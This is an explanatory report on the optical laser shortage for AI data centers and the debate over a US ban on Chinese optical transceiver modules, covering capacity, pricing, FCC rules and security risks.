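Yield can increase or reduce this gain. If 60 percent of the chips on the small wafer work but only 45 percent on the large one, the gain falls from 4.4 to about 3.3. Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, says the company's 6-inch lines already have better yields than its 3-inch lines, which would put the gain above 4.4. 许's account of the claim gives no percentages and does not name the devices, and good yields on CW lasers would not guarantee good yields on 200G EMLs, which tolerate less variation.

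A factory that gets four times as many lasers from each larger wafer may not produce four times as many finished lasers. The machines that grow the crystal layers hold fewer large wafers at once, so their output per run rises by much less than fourfold. Larger wafers reduce handling in many of the later steps, but every chip still needs testing, so the factory needs more test equipment as it makes more chips.

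### Silicon photonics moves demand to CW lasers

Silicon photonics modules need fewer lasers, and they are the quickest remedy because manufacturers already ship them in volume. In early 2026, Lumentum expected silicon photonics to become the main design for 1.6T modules, but it expected its own EML shipments to still rise sharply. Silicon photonics has slowed the growth in demand for EMLs, but demand is still growing.

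CW lasers are now scarce as well. SemiAnalysis says their supply is particularly tight for near-packaged optics, which place the optical parts beside the switch chip's package instead of inside it. Lumentum's CW laser for its own modules ran slightly late, and in the quarter to June 2026 only some of its first 1.6T modules used one. A module maker that switches from EMLs to CW lasers may therefore still have to wait, though not as long.

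The shortage of CW lasers should be easier to relieve than the shortage of 200G EMLs, because CW lasers are simpler to make. But the same factories make high-power CW lasers for CPO. If customers pay more for those, laser makers have reason to use new wafers for them first.

### Chinese laser makers

Yuanjie, a Chinese laser company, expected its net profit for the first half of 2026 to be about 13 to 14 times that of a year earlier as its data-center business grew, according to a July headline in 华尔街见闻. The increase suggests that customers are buying its lasers in volume, but it does not show which speeds they are buying. A large supply of Yuanjie's CW lasers would help makers of silicon photonics modules. To ease the shortage of EML modules, Yuanjie would have to ship 100G or 200G EMLs in volume.

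According to StatementDog, Lumentum said in August that Chinese InP plants had had no material effect on it and that its better technology and yields let it charge more. Lumentum has an interest in saying this, but its results so far support it. Its operating margin, excluding certain accounting charges, rose from 36.6 percent in the quarter ending in June to 42.3 percent in the next quarter. Serious competition in its main products would probably have pushed prices down.

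TrendForce's market shares also imply that Chinese companies and all other makers outside the top five together have at most 26 percent of CW laser capacity, since none of the five leading makers is from mainland China. Chinese lasers could still relieve the CW shortage, because the gap is about that size, but only if hyperscalers approve them.

### Co-packaged optics

Nvidia says its switches with CPO need a quarter as many lasers per port as switches with equivalent pluggable modules. This is plausible if the modules use EMLs, because an 800G module with four 200G lanes needs four of them, and a single strong CW laser could replace all four. One high-end Nvidia switch has 512 ports of 800G, so the number of lasers at the switch would fall from 2,048 to 512.

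CPO doesn't save lasers compared with silicon photonics pluggable modules, which can already feed four lanes from one CW laser and so also need 512 lasers for the switch. For buyers who already use these modules, the main benefit of CPO is lower power use.

The lasers for CPO are also harder to make. Light loses strength on its way from the external module to the chip, and one laser often has to serve more lanes. Coherent is developing CW lasers of 400 milliwatts, about six times the 63 milliwatts that each laser input on Johnson and colleagues' prototype module chip can accept. A higher-power laser generally needs a longer chip, so fewer fit on a wafer. The demand for InP therefore depends on more than the number of lasers:

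InP area = ports × lasers per port × area per laser ÷ yield

If a CPO laser takes up twice as much wafer as an EML and has the same yield, Nvidia's fourfold reduction in lasers only halves the InP needed per port. Doubling the number of ports would cancel that saving. The number could more than double because optics have begun to replace copper links, which use no lasers, inside the rack.

CPO will also arrive too late to help much before 2028. Lumentum expects demand for its ultra-high-power chips to start rising in the second half of 2027 and its leading customer to deploy CPO at scale in 2028, according to 鲍 in *Lumentum电话会*. The company describes near-packaged optics as entirely additional business. By November it had won a second large order for near-packaged or co-packaged optics, with purchase commitments of more than $5 billion. Until these systems replace pluggable modules in large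 numbers, their lasers add to the demand on InP plants.

### The risk of a glut

Much of the new capacity will open at around the same time. Coherent aims to finish its second doubling by the end of 2027, Greensboro follows in mid-2028, and the companies that TrendForce tracks are expanding too. A teaser for a September article on the same site as Yicai's *美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急 2029年初产能已售罄* (2026) warned of rising volumes and falling prices in optics. Most of the projects it covers take one to three years, and a plant that opens after demand for its product has peaked leaves its owner with depreciation costs and too few orders.

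The risk of oversupply is greatest for plants that can make only one generation of laser. Lumentum still sells mostly 100G EMLs but has already demonstrated a 400G chip for future 3.2T modules. Buyers could have too many 100G lasers while still waiting for faster ones.

The optics industry has had a severe glut before. During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, network builders ordered far more equipment than they could use, then cut their purchases sharply in 2001. JDS Uniphase, which spun off Lumentum in 2015, wrote off tens of billions of dollars, mostly for companies it had bought with its own highly valued shares. Today's largest buyers are richer than many of those network builders were, and some have signed take-or-pay contracts. These contracts protect a supplier's income for a few years, but a hyperscaler with a large stock of unused lasers will order less when its contract ends.

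Fear of a glut can also prolong the shortage. Moadel reports that Amit Daryanani, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, saw signs in October that InP manufacturers were wavering on their plans to expand. Ehsan (2026), in *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*, asks whether Coherent's spending on capacity will pay off before its biggest orders arrive. Companies with such doubts may build more slowly, which would make Hurlston's 2029 date more likely.

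### Signs of which forecast is right

The date through which Lumentum is sold out is useful mainly for how quickly it moves. In March 2026 the company was sold out for about 21 months ahead, and by October for at least 26. If the date moves by less than three months in a quarter, the queue is shortening. The wait for a buyer without a reservation is a better measure of the shortage, because long contracts can fill an order book even when supply is adequate.

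Comparing prices for the same laser is more informative than tracking the average price, which can rise simply because customers move from 100G to 200G chips. A fall in the prices of both 200G EMLs and CW lasers would be strong evidence that the shortage was ending, but a fall in 100G EML prices alone would suggest that buyers were switching to 200G.

Few buyers will cancel a take-or-pay order, so the first sign of duplicate orders may be requests to delay deliveries or exchange one type of laser for another. Rising stocks of unused lasers at module makers would also suggest duplicate orders. However, if buyers delay deliveries because a data center has no power, demand may only have moved to a later quarter.

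Among the lasers Coherent makes on 6-inch wafers, yields matter most for 200G EMLs. If those yields match the yields on smaller wafers and customers approve the chips during 2027, the shortage could end well before 2029. If only the CW lasers yield well, makers of silicon photonics modules will get relief first, and buyers of the fastest EMLs will keep waiting.

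## Whether the United States should shut out Chinese modules

Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese modules. American hyperscalers get most of their modules from Chinese companies, and the ban would take effect while modules were still in short supply worldwide. Supporters fear that Beijing could use the modules to spy on American data centers or shut them down. Opponents reply that a module can do little harm and that other suppliers can't make enough of them.

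### How large the dependence is

Estimates of the Chinese share differ mainly because they measure different things. Cignal AI estimates that InnoLight had 34 percent of data-center optical component revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts the company's share of module revenue at about 27 percent in 2025. The two figures are compatible because InnoLight was growing fast. Cignal AI put its share at 25 percent in early 2025, so its average share for that year should fall between 25 and 34 percent.

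Both firms give Chinese suppliers as a group about 60 percent of revenue. Counterpoint also gives them nearly two-thirds of all modules by number. Together, Counterpoint's two figures imply that the average Chinese module sells for about three-quarters of the price of the average module from elsewhere:

(60 ÷ 66.7) ÷ (40 ÷ 33.3) = 0.75

Some of that gap may come from a different mix of products and not from lower prices for the same module.

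TrendForce estimates in I-Connect007 that Chinese companies will have 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for modules in 2026. InnoLight, Eoptolink and other exporters that serve North America account for 46 percent, which is the better guide to what a ban could remove. AI clusters depend on these companies more than the overall shares suggest. InnoLight and Eoptolink together have more than 60 percent of the market at 800G and above, according to LightCounting figures in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*.

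### How InnoLight and Eoptolink grew

Google invested in InnoLight as early as 2014, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Counterpoint attributes the company's lead more to manufacturing skill than to cheap labor. A 1.6T module needs parts aligned to within nanometers and must shed a lot of heat, and InnoLight can build such modules in very large numbers with few rejects.

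Foreign customers supplied most of the growth. *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that InnoLight earned 87 percent of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78 percent. By early 2026 Eoptolink's exports had reached 96 percent of revenue, and InnoLight earned 62 percent of its revenue in the United States. American export controls contributed to this by keeping the best AI chips from Chinese cloud companies. Those companies' smaller clusters mostly use 100G and 400G modules, so the fastest modules have few buyers in China.

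Both companies have expanded outside mainland China to reduce their exposure to tariffs. They have automated lines in Thailand, and Counterpoint says that final assembly and testing for American customers often take place in Southeast Asia. Cignal AI says that Chinese vendors are also building capacity in Indonesia and that InnoLight uses a new brand, TeraHop, for its business outside China.

Many of the most valuable parts in Chinese modules come from American and Japanese companies. InnoLight and Eoptolink buy DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, and EMLs, CW lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. Under a ban, these suppliers would lose some of their largest customers. Investors still expected the American companies to gain. On the day Reuters reported the draft ban, Lumentum's shares rose 7 percent and Coherent's 11 percent.

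### What Washington has done so far

The Trump administration excluded optical transceivers from the tariffs it introduced in 2025. In August 2026 Cignal AI still cited the exclusion as a reason to doubt a ban, but it gave no current tariff rates for modules from China or Thailand. The exclusion is better evidence of the administration's priorities in 2025 than of what importers pay now.

In October 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, recommended adding InnoLight and Eoptolink to its list of Chinese military companies. The United States and China agreed to a trade truce the same month, and the Commerce Department then shelved several import restrictions, including one on Chinese data-center equipment. The Pentagon nonetheless listed InnoLight in June 2026. Electronics360 reports that InnoLight disputed the designation. The listing limits what government contractors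 can buy from the company, but it does not ban imports.

The draft ban became public on August 4, when Reuters cited four unnamed people as saying that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to bar imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. Aaj News carries the full Reuters story in *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026). Hendel and Desrochers confirmed the deliberations with three industry officials in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (2026). InnoLight said the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

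The FCC would probably act through its Covered List of equipment judged to be a national security risk. Companies cannot get the authorization they need to sell new models of listed equipment in the United States. *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the FCC can add equipment only after a finding from national security agencies. Since December 2025, the FCC has added foreign-made drones, consumer routers, power inverters and robots to the list. A listing would not force operators to remove modules they have already installed.

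In September the FCC completed a separate rule that denies equipment authorization to devices containing certain logic-bearing parts from companies on the Covered List (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). The rule leaves out optical transceivers (Kwon, 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*). The FCC can still add transceivers to the Covered List, so the rule did not settle what would happen to the draft ban, although some headlines treated the omission as a reprieve.

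On September 25 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a much narrower bill. It would stop the federal government from putting Chinese-made transceivers in its sensitive systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Hyperscalers could still use them in commercial clusters.

The latest report on the draft ban is a Reuters story from November 11, carried by AsiaOne as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Two of its sources said officials were considering a ban that would start with 3.2T modules, which are not yet in volume production. The FCC had still not discussed the ban publicly, and there appears to have been no decision by early December.

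### The case for a ban

After the November story, the House Select Committee said that a Pentagon-listed company "should not be wiring America's data centres" and urged the FCC to go ahead. The senators are concerned that Beijing could use the modules to disrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services, according to Sputnik's *美议员寻求将中国数据中心技术排除在敏感政府系统之外* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, told a House subcommittee in January that such components collect data and are vulnerable to attack.

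Officials also want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose telecom equipment proved slow and expensive to remove from American networks. Cignal AI rejects the comparison, partly because American operators had installed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment. But if removing so little equipment was hard, it makes sense to act before millions more modules are in place. On the other hand, a technician can replace a module in minutes, unlike a cell tower's radio equipment, so the lasting dependence is on the factories that make the modules.

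FAI's commentary focuses on this dependence. China could stop exporting modules in a crisis even if every one of them were harmless. Two equipment vendors who spoke anonymously in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* also suspected that the U.S. government's real aim was to remove a chokepoint. This is a good reason to build factories elsewhere, but banning Chinese modules before those factories exist would cause the shortage that the ban's supporters fear Beijing might cause.

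### The case against

Microsoft and other companies met White House officials in the weeks after the August report to warn about supply. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt data-center construction. He said cloud companies have already bought many of their AI chips, which would sit unused without transceivers. ITI had written to the FCC on August 13 asking it not to list the modules.

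Miller's warning applies more to a sudden ban on all Chinese modules than to a ban on new models. Under the latter, operators could keep importing the 800G and 1.6T models that already have authorization. But makers often revise their modules to cut costs or replace a scarce part, and Cignal AI expects the FCC to count such revisions as new models. In that case the ban would affect current products within months, whereas a ban that exempted minor revisions might have little effect until 3.2T modules arrived.

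China accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and has promised to respond to any measure that harms its interests. That accusation has little bearing on whether the modules are safe. The promise to retaliate matters more, because American laser makers also need materials from China.

### Whether a module could steal data

Spying through a module is conceivable because every bit on a link passes through it. *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) quotes consultants who disagree about the risk. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, points out that modern modules contain firmware, memory and a management interface. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, calls the module "a comparatively dumb device" and considers the near-term risk of espionage low.

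To steal data, a module would have to read the traffic, pick out what was valuable and send it somewhere. The DSP reads the traffic, and in most Chinese modules for American buyers it comes from Broadcom or Marvell, so a module maker would have to tamper with that chip or hide another one beside it. The module's small memory could also hold only a small fraction of a second's traffic, because a 1.6T link carries 200 gigabytes a second in each direction.

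The stolen data would then need a way out. Cignal AI notes that a transceiver has no external management connection of its own and that the switch or server it plugs into controls it. The management link is typically a slow two-wire connection that carries about a million bits a second. At that rate, one second of traffic from a 1.6T link would take more than 18 days to leave:

1.6 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 1.6 million seconds

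An attacker who wanted only a password or an encryption key would need to send far fewer bits, but the switch would still have to accept and forward them. The module could instead try to hide the bits in ordinary traffic, but they would then have to reach a machine that the attacker controlled.

Encryption removes most of the remaining risk. Many hyperscalers use MACsec, a standard that encrypts data between two pieces of network equipment. If the switch encrypts each packet before it reaches the module, the module can read the packet's size, timing and local addresses, but not its contents. The receiving switch also rejects altered packets. Cignal AI says hyperscalers specify MACsec "in many cases", so some links lack it. Requiring it on sensitive links would reduce the risk of theft at much lower cost than a ban.

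### Whether a module could shut down a network

Sabotage is much easier than theft, because a module only has to stop working. Its firmware controls the laser's current and temperature, and a hidden instruction could switch the laser off on a set date or after a signal. Encrypting the data would not prevent this. If thousands of modules from one supplier failed together, a training cluster would stop until the operator replaced them, and in a shortage the operator might have no spares.

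Cignal AI concludes that Chinese modules pose "no bona fide security risk", which is convincing for bulk data theft but too strong for sabotage. Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, an article from a parts distributor, says nobody has publicly reported a confirmed case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to data. There is also no sign that a Chinese supplier has sabotaged its modules, but this is less reassuring because a hidden shutdown function would leave no trace until someone used it. An attacker could use it on a large scale only once, though, and InnoLight would then lose most of its revenue.

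Flavio Villanustre, a security executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that mandatory testing would be more reasonable than a blanket ban. Tests can detect unauthorized chips and firmware that differs from an approved version, but they may miss a few lines of code set to run on a particular date. Operators can also inspect the source code, control every firmware update and avoid relying on one supplier for all the links in a cluster. Excluding all Chinese modules from military and intelligence systems, as the September bill would, is reasonable because those systems need relatively few modules and a shutdown could kill people.

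### How long replacement would take

Counterpoint says that companies such as Coherent and Lumentum cannot absorb InnoLight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. That is a minimum, though Fusion Worldwide presents it as an estimate of how long replacement would take. Vendors who spoke to Fierce Network thought a rushed effort to build modules in the United States would take two to three years, and moving the whole supply chain there perhaps five to ten. Cignal AI, which considers assembly the hardest step to replace, also expects it to take years.

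TrendForce's figures show the size of the task. Non-Chinese companies have about 44 percent of manufacturing capacity, and the Chinese exporters that serve North America have 46 percent. To replace those exporters completely, the non-Chinese companies would have to slightly more than double their capacity:

(44 + 46) ÷ 44 = 2.05

That assumes demand stays the same, but demand is rising fast. The United States might not need to replace all the Chinese modules, because buyers in other countries could take them and leave some non-Chinese modules for American buyers. Such swaps could only help a little, though, because American hyperscalers are the largest buyers.

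InnoLight's growth shows that doubling capacity is possible, but the company already had trained workers, proven processes and customers' approval. Its rivals would also need to believe that the ban would last. Cignal AI doubts that contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet would invest heavily if Washington might lift the ban in six months. The FCC has already exempted some models from its ban on foreign drones.

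Price is another obstacle to production in the United States. One of the two vendors cited by Fierce Network said customers expect to pay 5 to 7 percent more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect a difference closer to 25 percent. Both vendors wanted any restriction to come with subsidies or guaranteed buyers. Without that support, hyperscalers would have good reason to look for exemptions.

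A ban would hurt smaller buyers first. Hyperscalers can sign long contracts directly with Coherent or Lumentum, whereas a regional data center usually buys through distributors. Mahapatra expects buyers to rush for non-Chinese modules as soon as a ban is announced, even if it takes effect much later. By then, hyperscalers may have reserved all of those modules, leaving none for companies without contracts.

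### A ban that starts at 3.2T

The threshold under discussion would avoid most of this disruption. Morgan Stanley expects production of 3.2T modules to start growing in 2028 and operators to install them widely in 2029, according to AsiaOne. An early decision would give other manufacturers about two years to prepare, which is close to the vendors' estimate of how long a rushed effort would take. Hyperscalers could test non-Chinese suppliers when they move to 3.2T, instead of approving replacements for modules that already work.

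InnoLight would lose a market in which Cignal AI expects it to be one of the leaders. But the threshold would not cover Chinese 800G and 1.6T modules, which operators could keep buying and using for years. If those modules are a serious threat today, 2029 is too late to act. The threshold makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese factories than as protection against sabotage, and the modules already in use would still need encryption and firmware checks.

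### Company or place of manufacture

InnoLight's plants in Thailand would protect it from a rule on goods made in China, but not from a rule that names the company. The FCC's recent listings instead cover all foreign production, whatever the maker's nationality. Arnold & Porter expects a transceiver listing to do the same, which would include modules that American companies assemble abroad.

| Module | Rule naming Chinese companies | Rule on goods made in China | Rule on all foreign production |
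|---|---|---|---|
| InnoLight, made in China | Barred | Barred | Barred unless exempt |
| InnoLight, made in Thailand | Barred | Allowed | Barred unless exempt |
| American company, made in China | Allowed | Barred | Barred unless exempt |
| American company, made in Malaysia | Allowed | Allowed | Barred unless exempt |

A vendor told Fierce Network that nobody makes transceivers in the United States in any volume. A rule against all foreign production would therefore bar almost every new module until the government granted exemptions. Three sources told Reuters that the FCC planned to impose such a rule and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. In practice, the ban would depend on the supplier's nationality, so moving more production to Thailand would not help InnoLight, which is Chinese. For products listed earlier, companies seeking approval have had to disclose their full supply chains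 and submit detailed plans to move production to the United States. If the same conditions applied to transceivers, slow approvals could also delay new models from Coherent and Lumentum.

Relabeling complicates enforcement. Cignal AI asks how a rule would treat a module that InnoLight makes and Cisco sells under its own brand. The FCC proposed new rules on this practice in August. TrendForce says a ban could also extend to network switches with co-packaged or near-packaged optics from Chinese companies, and an operator cannot simply swap those optics for another brand's.

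### What China could withhold

China has required export permits for indium phosphide since February 2025, so it can hold up exports from AXT's Chinese factories by delaying permits, without announcing an embargo. *FCC Transceiver Ban Would Cut 60% of AI Data Center Supply*, an anonymous post, says prices rose 250 percent after the controls but gives too little detail to rely on. It also says China controls 70 percent of the world's indium phosphide. Fusion Worldwide gives the same percentage for refined indium, which is more plausible because two of the leading wafer suppliers are Japanese. Buying Japanese wafers reduces the risk from AXT's permits, but the Japanese suppliers still need indium.

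Rare earths give Beijing another way to retaliate. The isolators in a module usually contain a small magnet and a garnet crystal made with rare-earth elements. Cignal AI thinks Chinese controls could cut off the supply of isolators and disrupt indium phosphide production. China's rare-earth controls in 2025 helped bring about the truce, and Reuters links the administration's milder policy since then to them.

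Beijing has already retaliated against other FCC measures. On August 5, the day after the Reuters story, it tightened checks on drone exports to the United States and barred an American testing company from doing business in China for working with the FCC. The Chinese government described these steps, none of which applied to optical materials, as a response to earlier American restrictions, including the FCC's drone ban.

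Chinese modules contain American and Japanese parts, which Cignal AI underrates when it says the United States has little leverage if China withholds key components. Kwon notes that Chinese companies make few of their own high-end optical parts. Without Broadcom's and Marvell's DSPs, InnoLight would struggle to make its fastest modules. GII Research's *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring*, a summary of a TrendForce report, says American export controls include no separate embargo on optical interconnects, although controls on advanced computing can affect them indirectly. The House Select Committee asked the Commerce Department in 2024 to consider limits on photonics technology for China, but no known rule specifically bars sales of lasers or DSPs to Chinese module makers. Such a rule would also cut off the modules that American hyperscalers buy from InnoLight.

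Withholding materials would also hurt China, since its module makers depend on lasers that foreign companies make from indium phosphide. Beijing could try to limit the damage by granting permits only for wafers that end up in Chinese modules. Lumentum and Coherent would then run short of materials just as American buyers turned to them to replace InnoLight.
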